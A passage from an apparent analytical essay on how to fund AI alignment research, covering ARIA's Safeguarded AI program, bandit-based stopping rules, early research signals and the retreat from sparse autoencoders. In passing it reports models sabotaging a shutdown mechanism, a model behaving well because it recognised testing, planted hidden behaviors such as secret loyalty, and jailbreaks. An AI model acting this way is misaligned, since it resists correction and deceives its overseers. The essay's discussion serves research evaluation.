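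The field also has gaps that nobody else is filling. AI companies have good reasons to pay for safety research that improves their products, but less reason to fund research that helps their competitors just as much. Other funders can close these gaps, though, and Coefficient Giving's budget is growing so fast that a manager working on a popular agenda adds something only if her program organizes the work better than ordinary grants would.

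Private foundations can hire quickly and write unusual contracts without the special legal powers that the government agencies DARPA and ARPA-E needed. Coefficient's grantmakers already have wide discretion over what to fund, but they have little time to design a program around one problem and visit its teams every quarter.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also gives its program directors wide authority, runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that is probably the closest thing to a DARPA program in AI safety. The original plan, which David Dalrymple (known as davidad) set out in early 2024, was for AI to help run power grids, clinical trials and other critical systems under mathematical guarantees of safety. A "gatekeeper" would check those guarantees, and the program's demonstrations would help build a consensus that powerful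 AI should operate only with such a check.

ARIA divided the work into three technical areas, and by December 2026 it had changed all of them:

| Original area | Original plan | What ARIA did |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Mathematical languages and software for describing systems and checking proofs | Kept it, renamed it Tooling and widened its scope |
| Machine learning | One £18 million grant to develop AI that could use those tools | Canceled it before choosing a winner |
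| Applications | Trial uses in areas such as energy and telecommunications, followed by a second phase | Dropped the second phase and moved the focus to cybersecurity |

The machine-learning area had the most conventional staging. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* invited people to develop a new organization to do the work. ARIA planned to pay up to five teams for three and a half months to develop full proposals. One winner would then work from early 2026 to the end of 2027 toward milestones it had agreed on with the program team.

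ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives Dalrymple's account of the decision to cancel the competition. Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. General-purpose models would probably soon have many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to create, so Dalrymple told two colleagues that the competition would more likely than not end without a winner. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Applications were about to close, and Dalrymple had not realized that stopping was an option. The chief executive approved the cancellation on a call.

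No rule agreed in advance would have produced this decision, because the reason for the grant had disappeared without anything going wrong with any team. The decision also went against the manager's own plan, which counts in favor of the model. But Dalrymple needed a colleague to suggest it, even though he already had all the necessary authority.

ARIA had good grounds for its forecast. It cites a 2025 test in which ordinary language models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny and 27% in another, Lean. Models have improved a great deal since. But the cancellation made the program rely more on AI models that companies build, because the £18 million was meant for a nonprofit with strong governance and security. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann lists as an open question whether those models will stay reliable and steerable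 enough.

Nora Ammann, who had worked on the program since before it began, became its director in 2026, and Dalrymple became an adviser. The revised plan moved the £18 million to tooling, gave up on an early international consensus about gatekeepers, and turned to making society more resilient. ARIA explained on the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it had dropped the second phase of applications because its plan had assumed that companies might not make the riskiest AI models openly available, which turned out to be false.

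ARIA let the application projects already under way run to their scheduled end and left the tooling contracts unchanged. It canceled plans but did not take money away from a working team, which would have been a harder test of a manager. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least seven of the program's 22 theory projects as closed in September 2026, but they may have finished.

The new cybersecurity work looks more like DARPA's. In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, the agency said it would fund three to six teams, at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build software with machine-checked proofs of its security. An independent team would try to break it. Each cycle lasts eight weeks:

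1. The teams build and verify a component for six weeks.
2. The independent team attacks it for one week.
3. The teams study the results for one week and propose their next target, which needs ARIA's approval.

A team that joined at the start would go through about seven cycles by November 2027. With six teams, the program would make around 40 decisions about what to work on next, compared with six in a yearly grant round. That is much closer to the repeated choices that bandit rules assume. But the work in each cycle has to fit into six weeks of building, which suits software components better than new theory.

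ARIA planned to notify the winners by July 31 and start work on September 1, but in early December it was still promising to announce them "in the coming months", so there are no results to judge.

A donor who gave to this program in 2024 to make AI itself safer would now be paying largely for secure software. That may well be a better use of the money, since AI has made cyberattacks cheaper and verified software is hard to attack. But a manager with the power to change a program can also change its purpose. A funder who cares about a particular agenda should say in advance how far the manager may move from it, and what happens to the money if the manager goes further.

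### Dependence on one person's taste

Safeguarded AI is based on the belief that mathematical proof is a practical route to trustworthy AI. If that belief is wrong, most of the £59 million will have funded the wrong research. Goldstein and Kearney also found signs that ARPA-E's directors differed in which projects they chose, so an applicant's chances may depend on who is in charge.

The simplest way to reduce the risk of overlooking the best agenda is to hire managers who disagree. If each manager has a 30% chance of overlooking it, the chance that two managers who choose independently both do so is 9%. The chance is higher if they share blind spots. ARPA-E also holds an open competition about every three years for proposals that fit its mission but none of its programs. One of its officials said this turns up areas the agency "had no idea existed".

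Fixed terms limit the damage a bad manager can do. Goldstein and Kearney add that directors who can't make a career at the agency have no incentive to build a record of safe choices. This argument is weaker in alignment, where a departing manager may well want a job at an organization she has funded. ARPA-E hands a proposal to another director when the first has a conflict of interest, and an alignment fund would have to do this often.

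### Missing failures in the DARPA record

DARPA's admirers point to the internet, GPS and stealth aircraft. The agency's list of successes comes partly from a report it commissioned for its fiftieth anniversary. Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academic researchers, Roland and Shiman, who had gained access to DARPA's internal archives. Roland and Shiman used the archives to write a history of a single initiative, on machine intelligence.

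The famous cases prove little, as a rough count shows. If DARPA had always employed about 100 managers on terms of three to five years, it would have had between 1,400 and 2,300 terms since 1958, and a dozen famous successes would be fewer than one for every hundred terms. That could still be an excellent return, because a success as valuable as the internet can make up for many failures. But an alignment fund that hires two managers for three years each should expect neither to produce anything comparable, and it won't learn from two managers whether the model works.

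### Who would use the result

DARPA is part of the Department of Defense, which can buy what DARPA's programs produce. Azoulay and Li argue that research contracts work best when the funder can specify what it wants, as in defense, where one large customer sets the objectives. Grants suit research whose results nobody can specify in advance.

Even ARPA-E projects, which develop products that people might buy, face what Physics Today describes as a "valley of death" after the award, when they need more money to reach the market. An alignment fund has a harder time getting its results used, because the most likely users are a few AI companies that can ignore them.

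A manager can make up for part of this by recruiting users early. ARIA asks its cybersecurity teams for a credible route to adoption and keeps a network of infrastructure operators who can say what they need. It may also reassign the commercial rights if a team has done nothing to deploy its system within a year of finishing. Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will use the program's tools to train their models, since a proof checker is hard for a model to cheat.

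All of this works for software that a bank or a power company would want anyway. It would also work for a monitoring tool if an AI company agreed at the outset to try the winning version. Only other researchers would use a theory of how trained systems generalize, so an ordinary grant with a lenient first review is a better fit.

### Finding the managers

A program manager has to understand the research well enough to design a program, overrule reviewers and tell a team to stop. Manifund expects AI safety funders to give $1.85 billion in 2026. At DARPA's ratio of one manager for every $30 million a year, that would require about 60 managers, the top of Hazell's range for all the grantmakers in the field. Many of those grantmakers are generalists, and the specialists who could do the job can earn more at an AI company.

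Fixed terms should make recruitment easier, since a researcher may be willing to leave the laboratory for three years but not for good. Azoulay and colleagues list several former DARPA managers who went on to lead universities and research agencies. A fund can also train its own successors, as ARIA did when it promoted Ammann from technical specialist to program director.

Managers also need support. ARPA-E has its own contracting and legal staff, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking*, and ARIA lists two support staff and a technical adviser alongside Ammann. If a similar team cost $800,000 a year, it would take 8% of the example fund's $10 million round, but 32% of a program that spent $2.5 million a year. The example fund could therefore afford one manager at most, and only if she directed most of its money at a single problem. It would have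 to give up testing its other 15 agendas unless other funders interested in the same problem shared the cost.

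## Reading early signs of research success

A program manager can end a project at any time, but she must decide using the evidence available then, long before anyone knows whether the research will make AI safer. Evidence may arrive too late to use, measure the wrong thing, or be noisy enough that a good project fails its test by chance.

A funder can deal with delay by acting on earlier signs, and with noise by running more tests. But more tests of the wrong thing only make the funder more confident in a wrong answer. For example, in *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two published deception probes on honest material, such as sarcasm or an actor rehearsing a liar's line. These probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and they often classified the honest material as deceptive. More tests of the original kind would only have measured more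 precisely how well the probes detect text that sounds deceptive.

The remedies also conflict, because the sooner a funder can see a signal, the further it tends to be from the outcome that matters.

### What delay costs

If results take two years, the example fund spends $20 million over its first two rounds before it learns anything. Results from the first round can guide the third and fourth, and results from the second can guide only the fourth. Only other funders can use the results of the last two rounds, which cost another $20 million. Under sequential halving, the fund would have to drop eight of its 16 agendas without any evidence.

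Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that when each option has a fixed average payoff, delay adds an amount of regret that depends on how many results are outstanding. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), this added regret does not grow with the horizon.

That is reassuring for a fund with many rounds ahead, but the example fund has only four. The $2.5 million trial of an untried agenda described earlier loses 1.5 units of progress at the start, and each later round that can use the result gains 2 units on average. The trial's net gain is 4.5 units if the result takes one year, 2.5 if it takes two, and 0.5 if it takes three. A fund with 20 rounds would also lose 2 units for each extra year, but its net gain with a one-year wait would be 36.5 units.

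*Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) extends the result to options that share features, as agendas share assumptions. Delay again adds a separate loss, and the limit on that loss depends on the longest average delay of any option. One theoretical agenda that takes five years to produce anything could therefore account for most of the loss from delay in a portfolio.

Delay does more damage when payoffs can shift in any way, which bandit theorists call the adversarial case. Joulani and colleagues handle it by running several copies of a bandit rule and giving each new decision to a copy that isn't waiting for a result. Each copy then learns from only part of the evidence. If the rule's regret normally grows with the square root of the number of decisions, having three results outstanding doubles the guaranteed limit on regret. Alignment funding probably lies between the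 two cases, since AI systems change and applicants adapt, but nobody is rearranging the payoffs to defeat the funder.

### Acting on partial results

Most projects produce partial results before they finish, and a funder can use these to predict the final outcome. Spotify faced a similar prediction problem with new podcasts. It wanted to recommend shows that people would still be listening to two months later, but it had no two-month data on new shows. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on complete listening records for older shows. The model predicts a new show's 60-day result from the days so far and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The system then uses Thompson sampling to choose what to recommend. In a live test, it did significantly better with partial results than without them.

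The benefit depends on how much the early days reveal about the outcome. If they reveal nothing, Zhang and colleagues' guarantee is no better than the usual one for a player who waits for the final result.

Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, studied when early observations help at all. In their model, each choice leads at once to a visible state, such as a preliminary grade, and the final result depends on that state. With K options, T decisions, a delay of d decisions and S possible states, regret grows roughly as:

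- √((K + d) × T) without early observations
- √((K + S) × T) with them, if S is smaller than d

With 16 agendas, a delay of 32 grants and three possible grades, the formulas imply that using early grades reduces regret by about 37%, though they leave out constants. This holds only if each grade keeps leading to the same average final result. If that average can shift arbitrarily, early grades do not improve the worst case.

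### The surrogate index

A funder usually has several early measures, and they may disagree. The surrogate index, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Surrogate Index*, combines them by how well each one predicts the late outcome. Suppose a school wants to know whether smaller classes will raise graduation rates, but has only this year's test scores:

1. It takes older records that include both test scores and graduation. Suppose each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.5-point rise in the graduation rate, and each extra point in reading with a 1-point rise.
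2. It runs an experiment, in which smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2.
3. It multiplies and adds: 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4. Smaller classes should raise the graduation rate by about 4 percentage points.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in California that had nine years of records at four sites. They hid the later results at one site, Riverside, and used the other three to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare receipt predicted later employment. Their estimate from six quarters of data came close to the true nine-year effect, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited for the later results.

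The method needs three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: within the experiment, nothing unmeasured affects both who gets the treatment and how they do.
- Surrogacy: the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures.
- Comparability: the early measures predict the late outcome in the same way in the old records and the new experiment.

Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend. For example, smaller classes might raise earnings by teaching children to cooperate, which test scores don't measure. Testing the assumption requires data that include both the treatment and the late outcome. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of early measures that have predicted late outcomes correctly in several studies.

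Companies use these methods heavily. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that practitioners sometimes just multiply the short-run effect on a metric by a conversion factor to estimate the long-run effect, much as a funder might treat two-year citations as a guide to lasting influence. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) checked the full surrogate index on Netflix experiments and concluded that running more, shorter tests was probably worth the lost reliability.

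An early measurement of an outcome is not always a good predictor of its long-term value, though. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index matched the effect on 18-month revenue after one month of data, but choosing customers by their revenue in the first one to six months did no detectably better than the existing policy. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a worse possibility, the surrogate paradox, in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention. Similarly, a monitoring technique could do well on every early measure and still cause harm if companies came to rely on it for systems that can evade it.

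Building an index for alignment would require past projects with records of both their early signs and their final outcome, which is whether the project made superintelligent AI safer. No project has a final outcome yet because superintelligence doesn't exist. Its arrival wouldn't provide a good dataset either, since every project would share that one event, and most of the money would already have been spent.

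A funder could fit an index of early signs to a nearer outcome, such as whether other researchers still use a method three years later. That would replace some guesswork, but the funder would still have to judge how that outcome bears on aligning superintelligence. Comparability is also doubtful, because a relationship that holds for this year's models may fail for systems that can recognize when they are being tested.

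### Six signals

Alignment funders have at least six early signals to choose from. The delays below are rough estimates.

| Signal | What a good result shows | Delay | How a team could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Other researchers noticed the work | Two years or more | Choose fashionable topics |
| Replication | The finding holds when someone else tries it | Weeks to a year | Pick a friendly team that reuses the same flawed setup |
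| Use by AI companies | Someone with real systems finds it worth the trouble | One to several years | Build what companies already want, or arrange a token trial |
| Planted-flaw tests | The method finds a problem that researchers put there | Days to weeks | Tune the method to the test models |
| Expert forecasts | Informed people expect success | Almost none | Lobby the forecasters |
| Graded reviews | Specialists think finished work answered its question | Weeks | Write for the grader |

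Citations have the longest record of any measure, but they mostly reflect attention. They can even rise because a finding is doubtful, since anyone who disputes it has to cite it. Gupta and colleagues describe an experiment in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism after researchers had told them to allow shutdown. A follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) traced much of the behavior to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

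Replication tests whether an early finding is real, but alignment researchers seem to do little of it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers as a pilot and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its main claim. With so few papers in the sample, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28%. Replication is one of the few signals a funder can pay for when it needs one, though a successful replication doesn't show that the finding matters.

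Replications cost money, so the fund has to choose which results to check. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, study a player who sees an early signal after each choice but can measure the true outcome only some of the time. Their method measures more often when the outcome would help to choose between competing policies and when the early signal leaves a lot of uncertainty. In one of their examples, the signal doesn't help tell which of two options is better, but it does show when a full measurement would be informative. A player who sees the signal before deciding whether to measure can keep total regret bounded however long the game lasts, while a player with the same measurement budget who must decide beforehand can face regret that grows with the length of the game.

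Replicating a project's results is worth a funder's money only if the outcome could change whether the funder renews the project. For example, if two projects with mixed results are competing for the last place in the next round, those are the two to replicate.

### What planted-flaw tests measure

In a planted-flaw test, researchers train a model to have a hidden fault and see whether a method can find it. These tests appeal to funders because they are quick and have a right answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent questions each model, then makes ten guesses about its behavior.

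The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second model to write many text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders, a popular way of splitting a model's activations into readable features, helped little on any type of model. Several tools that produced accurate clues when tested on their own failed to help the agent, because it underused them, couldn't tell the clues from noise or didn't turn them into a correct guess. A team that tests only its tool's output could therefore report success for a tool that doesn't help an investigator.

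The results also depend on how researchers planted the fault. Tools that read a model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that learned their behavior from written descriptions, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% on a comparable group that learned it from example conversations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 altered models and found that training on narrow data can leave obvious marks inside them, which makes some tests too easy.

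Planting a fault can also make a test misleading in the other direction. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared two models that showed the same planted behavior 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other had started repeating itself. Across 19 such models, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words worked better on the less damaged ones. Its performance had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's general knowledge score. They recommend checking that an altered model still resembles the original in ability and style before using it to judge a tool. A funder could make that check a condition of accepting the result.

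### Adoption, forecasts and graded reviews

Of the six signals, use by an AI company is probably the closest to what a funder wants, since a method can't protect a system unless someone applies it. But companies may adopt a method because it improves their products, or rely on one without disclosing it. The citation tests described earlier seem to have no equivalent for adoption, and creating one would require companies to list the methods they had tried and abandoned. A funder learns more by asking whether a method has ever changed a company's decision, for example by delaying a release, than by asking whether the company uses it.

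A funder can get forecasts almost immediately, and can score them if it asks questions that will soon have answers, such as whether an outside team will reproduce a result by next December. Navaie recommends structured expert judgment, which gives more weight to experts who have done well on checkable questions. But skill at one-year questions may not carry over to questions about superintelligence, and in a small field many forecasters will be judging their own agenda or a rival's.

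A funder can also ask specialists to grade finished work against the question the team set out to answer. Wang cites a study by Sorrell and colleagues (2018) of 1,561 outside reviews of 280 grant applications. The average score predicted the funding board's decision with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for a single reviewer's score, and using more than four reviewers added little. The study measured agreement with the board rather than research success, but four reviewers is a reasonable number to start with.

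AI judges are less stable than their popularity suggests. Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of model outputs with different judge models and different rules for borderline scores, and the measured rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A team that chose its judge and scoring rule after seeing the results could more than triple its reported rate without changing the model it tested.

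### Combining two signals

Suppose 10% of a fund's projects are good, and a signal like the seed test described earlier passes 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. Each pass multiplies the odds that a project is good by 80/20, or 4, so one pass raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9. If a second signal has the same pass rates and makes its errors independently, two passes raise the odds to 16 to 9, while one pass and one fail leave them at 1 to 9.

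The gain from the second signal depends on that independence. The table follows 100 projects.

| Evidence | Good projects left | Bad projects left | Chance that a remaining project is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| One pass | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Two passes, independent errors | 6.4 | 3.6 | 64% |
| Two passes, second signal copies the first half the time | 7.2 | 10.8 | 40% |
| Two passes, identical errors | 8 | 18 | 31% |

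In the seed example, the fund paid $13.5 million per success. Adding an independent second test, at $100,000 for each project that passed the first, would cut this to about $9.8 million. If the second test had the same errors as the first, the cost per success would instead rise to $13.8 million.

Early signs of success in alignment research can easily share mistakes. Citations, forecasts and graded reviews all depend on the opinions of the same few specialists, so an agenda that is merely fashionable could do well on all three. Gupta and colleagues found that many studies give AI judges the same leading phrase, "I am worried it might be harmful", which could bias them all in the same direction. They also audited a published deception benchmark and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the information needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive, although its creators had reported 97.1%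 agreement with human raters. A replication that reused those scenarios would have the same problem.

A better pair would be a planted-flaw test run by an outside group and a trial on a company's own models, because their likely errors have different causes. A fund can estimate how much two signals' errors overlap by looking at projects it later learned had failed. If the errors are independent, only about a fifth of the failures that passed the first signal will also have passed the second.

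Requiring two passes also loses 3.6 out of every ten good projects instead of two. Those losses may fall on the slowest and most original work. Good Science Project's *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience*, a newsletter article, quotes the Nobel laureate James Rothman saying he had five years of failure before an initial sign of success, which is longer than the example fund will exist. The article also repeats Ed Boyden of MIT's account that Brian Kobilka, another laureate, lost funding because his progress was too slow. It calls for a study comparing such cases with ordinary grants from the same period. Without one, we can't say how many slow projects deserved to lose their funding.

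### When the funder rewards the signal

These pass rates hold only if teams don't respond to the test. Suppose the fund announces that it will renew any team whose tool passes a particular planted-flaw test, and teams with weak ideas learn to tune their tools to it. If the pass rate of bad projects rises from 20% to 50%, the chance that a passing project is good falls from 31% to 15%. The number of passes also doubles, from 26 to 53, which the fund could easily mistake for progress. In Esposito and colleagues' terms, the link between the early state and the final result has shifted, so the fund can no longer rely on its past experience with the signal.

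Preliminary data may have distorted what researchers propose in American biomedical funding. Early results are useful evidence that an idea works, so NIH reviewers reward them. This gives applicants reason to do much of the research before they ask for money and to propose only what they already know will work. One chemistry laureate told Good Science Project that writing a proposal with enough early data to convince reviewers took a long time and many attempts. Craig Venter applied for money to sequence a bacterium's genome by a new method, started without waiting for an answer, and had nearly finished when the NIH rejected the proposal on the grounds that the method would not work. Roger Kornberg, another laureate, said that work had to be "virtually certain of success" to win funding. Wang also cites Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), who found that NIH renewal reviews appear to penalize researchers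 who change direction. The incentive is clear, but this evidence is mostly complaints from famous scientists and doesn't measure how far applicants changed their plans.

A fund can make gaming harder by keeping part of the test secret, for example by publishing some planted flaws for practice and grading teams on others. Navaie suggests independently verifying randomly chosen results and recording digital fingerprints of files so that later changes can be detected. Random checks complement Lee and Kosorok's targeted ones, because if a fund replicates only the results it finds puzzling, teams will learn to produce results that don't look puzzling. Lee and Kosorok's method keeps a minimum chance of measuring any case that bears on the choice between policies, unless the budget has run out.

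### Standards of evidence

Several researchers have proposed standards that a funder could borrow instead of inventing its own. Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence about a model's behavior:

- Behavioral: the model does something at a measured rate under stated conditions.
- Functional: the behavior reliably causes a harmful effect in realistic use.
- Causal: an experiment that changes a suspected cause changes the behavior as predicted.

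One view is that behavioral evidence can justify further investigation, but a safety argument that must hold up in new conditions needs causal evidence. A fund could apply this to its grants by accepting a behavioral result for a $300,000 seed grant and asking for more evidence before it commits $3 million.

Gupta and colleagues discuss the objection that strict standards delay action, as calls for more evidence once delayed tobacco regulation. They reply that people can act on weak evidence as long as they describe it as weak. This suits funders well, because they can act on weak evidence cheaply by making small grants.

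Navaie proposes a broader code with eight principles, each scored 0, 1 or 2. Raters who applied it to eight alignment papers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The code requires more when the stakes are higher. Exploratory work needs little more than clearly labeled guesses, a list of uncertainties and a statement of conflicts of interest. Claims used to steer research agendas, which include most of what a funder relies on, need an analysis plan written in advance, full reporting of negative results, and materials that let others repeat the work.

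The code measures how well researchers document a claim, so a careful study of an unimportant question could score highly. Teams could also learn to satisfy it without changing much. In Navaie's pilot, nine of ten papers already discussed their limitations substantively, but only one met the standard for openness.

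## Dropping an agenda and reviving one

Many alignment projects reach their renewal date without clearly succeeding or failing. A funder should stop paying for an agenda when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

The value of the next dollar includes what the fund would learn from spending it, if the fund could still use that knowledge. Money already spent doesn't count, since the fund can't get it back either way. A fund can also be right to drop an agenda that is going as well as ever, if a better use for the money has come along.

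### Quiet years

Suppose a fund thinks an agenda's central idea is 30% likely to be sound. If it is, each year of work has a 25% chance of producing a breakthrough. If it isn't, no breakthrough will ever come. After one year without a breakthrough, the chance that the idea is sound is:

0.30 × 0.75 / (0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70) = 24%

The chance that the idea is sound falls to 19% after a second quiet year and 15% after a third. If a sound idea had a 60% chance of producing a breakthrough in a given year, one quiet year would lower it to 15%. A quiet year is stronger evidence against an agenda that should have produced something quickly.

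To turn this into a stopping rule, suppose a year's work on the agenda costs $1 million, and the same money would produce one unit of progress in an established agenda. Suppose also that a breakthrough is worth 20 units, 5 directly and 15 because the fund could move later money to the agenda.

| Quiet years so far | Slow agenda (25%): chance it is sound | Units expected from next year | Fast agenda (60%): chance it is sound | Units expected from next year |
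|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1.50 | 30% | 3.60 |
| 1 | 24% | 1.22 | 15% | 1.76 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.97 | 6% | 0.77 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.77 | 3% | 0.32 |

The fund should drop either agenda after two quiet years, when another year is worth less than one unit. But the chance of being sound doesn't settle the matter by itself. At about 15%, the fast agenda is still worth funding and the slow one isn't. The cutoff is:

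lowest chance worth funding = value of the alternative / (yearly chance of a breakthrough × value of a breakthrough)

This gives 20% for the slow agenda and about 8% for the fast one. A fund in its last round would count only the 5 direct units, and shouldn't start the slow agenda unless other funders would use the result.

Economists call this kind of problem an exponential bandit, after a 2005 paper by Keller, Rady and Cripps, because the waiting time for a breakthrough follows an exponential distribution if the idea is sound. In their version, a breakthrough proves that an arm is good, and the player can keep pulling it. The best policy is again to continue until the chance that the arm is good falls to a cutoff. They also showed that players who can see each other's results free-ride, so the group explores too little.

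A team can always reply that its agenda is slow. If the yearly chance of a breakthrough is only 5%, five years without one lower the 30% to just 25%, so the lack of results is weak evidence against the agenda. But slowness also weakens the case for funding it, because a year's work is then worth only 0.3 units, and a breakthrough would have to be worth about 67 units to justify starting.

A year also counts as quiet only if the team spent it on the research. If it spent half the year hiring, the chance falls to about 27% instead of 24%. For some agendas, a quiet year is good news. Suppose a monitoring method is 70% likely to be sound, and attackers have a 50% chance of finding the hole within a year if it is unsound. After a year in which they try and fail, the chance that it is sound rises to 82%. If nobody tried to break it, the chance stays at 70%.

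### Sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2025

The best-documented case of a large alignment agenda losing support is research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which split a model's activations into readable features. Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones.

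In October 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding and presented features from an SAE as a better one. The median neuron scored zero on a 14-point scale of interpretability, much worse than the features. When Anthropic announced the paper, it wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science".

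Based on this evidence, a funder could reasonably have paid for a lot of SAE research. It could also have seen that the results came from a small, one-layer model, and that nobody knew whether the features would let researchers do anything simpler methods couldn't.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. Its members later concluded in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could do what they hoped. They had been measuring how accurately an SAE reconstructs a model's activations with few features. That score improved, but they couldn't say what score would be good enough. A funder would have seen a steady run of papers with rising scores. In the quiet-years calculation, most of those papers count as silence because they didn't test whether the idea was sound.

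In work that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described in March 2025, the team finally tested SAEs on a practical task. They tried to detect users' harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) that weren't in the training data. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a basic classifier trained on labeled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector built on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples, and one built on about 20 features fitted them but did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

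SAEs did help the team notice formatting quirks in its data that would have given the answers away. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on such tasks with simple methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an informal account of that project, the researchers admit that promising results repeatedly "tricked" them until they looked for a stronger baseline.

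Smith and colleagues wrote that they would not have changed course on their result alone, without negative results from other groups on probing, unlearning and steering. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a funder thought SAEs were 50% likely to become a major tool, and that a major tool would fail any one test half the time, while a minor one would fail 90% of the time. One failure would lower the 50% to 36%, and four would lower it to 9% if they happened for unrelated reasons.

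The team stopped its basic research on SAEs but kept using them, and said it might resume the research if someone made significant progress on their main faults. A funder could have made the same decision at the same time, because the comparison was public, and could probably have made it earlier by funding the comparison. The comparison used fewer than 9,000 examples and an existing open model, so it would have cost little compared with a year of SAE research.

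### The pragmatic turn

By December 2025 Google DeepMind's team had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. Its new approach, pragmatic interpretability, starts from a problem that matters for safety and measures progress on a proxy task. The team gives open-ended exploration about two weeks, and advises researchers to move on if they can't then find a task that would test what they think they have learned. This is a stopping rule for individual projects, and few research agendas could pass it in their first year.

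Their main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% on tests for misaligned behavior, largely because it could tell it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers weakened that awareness by editing the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The best edit came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and edits made with sparse autoencoders did no better.

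Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, had already changed his view of the whole field from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal", according to Wiblin, who interviewed him. A funder who wants steady gains should welcome that change, but one who needs a single large success was paying for the small chance of it and has more reason to regret the change.

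Evidence about SAEs kept arriving after the cutback. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while still explaining about 71% of the variation in the data, which confirmed that the earlier scores had meant little. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, argued that SAEs are poor at acting on known concepts but very good at finding unknown ones. SAEs had become a useful tool for one job, which deserves funding but not a large share of a field's budget.

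### The return to neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been wrong to move away from studying neurons. Cammarata, who had helped discover the best-known evidence for superposition, now blames that evidence on ordinary faults in an old image model and on weak tools. After changes to the model's architecture, with no change in its size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of a modern language model, about 90% of neurons had one main function when positive and negative activations were counted separately.

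The claim that a network had deliberately spread a concept across unrelated neurons rested on one published circuit, which Cammarata and a colleague found in 2019. To Cammarata's knowledge, nobody has published a second. A funder could have learned this by asking for another example, and a few months of searching would have cost almost nothing compared with the SAE research that followed.

Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialized parts of one open model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Using short written descriptions of neurons, a second model could tell passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

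Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Part 2, which matters more to a funder, reports that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. SAEs also did worse than this kind of classifier in 2025. But neurons need no training or labels, steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors.

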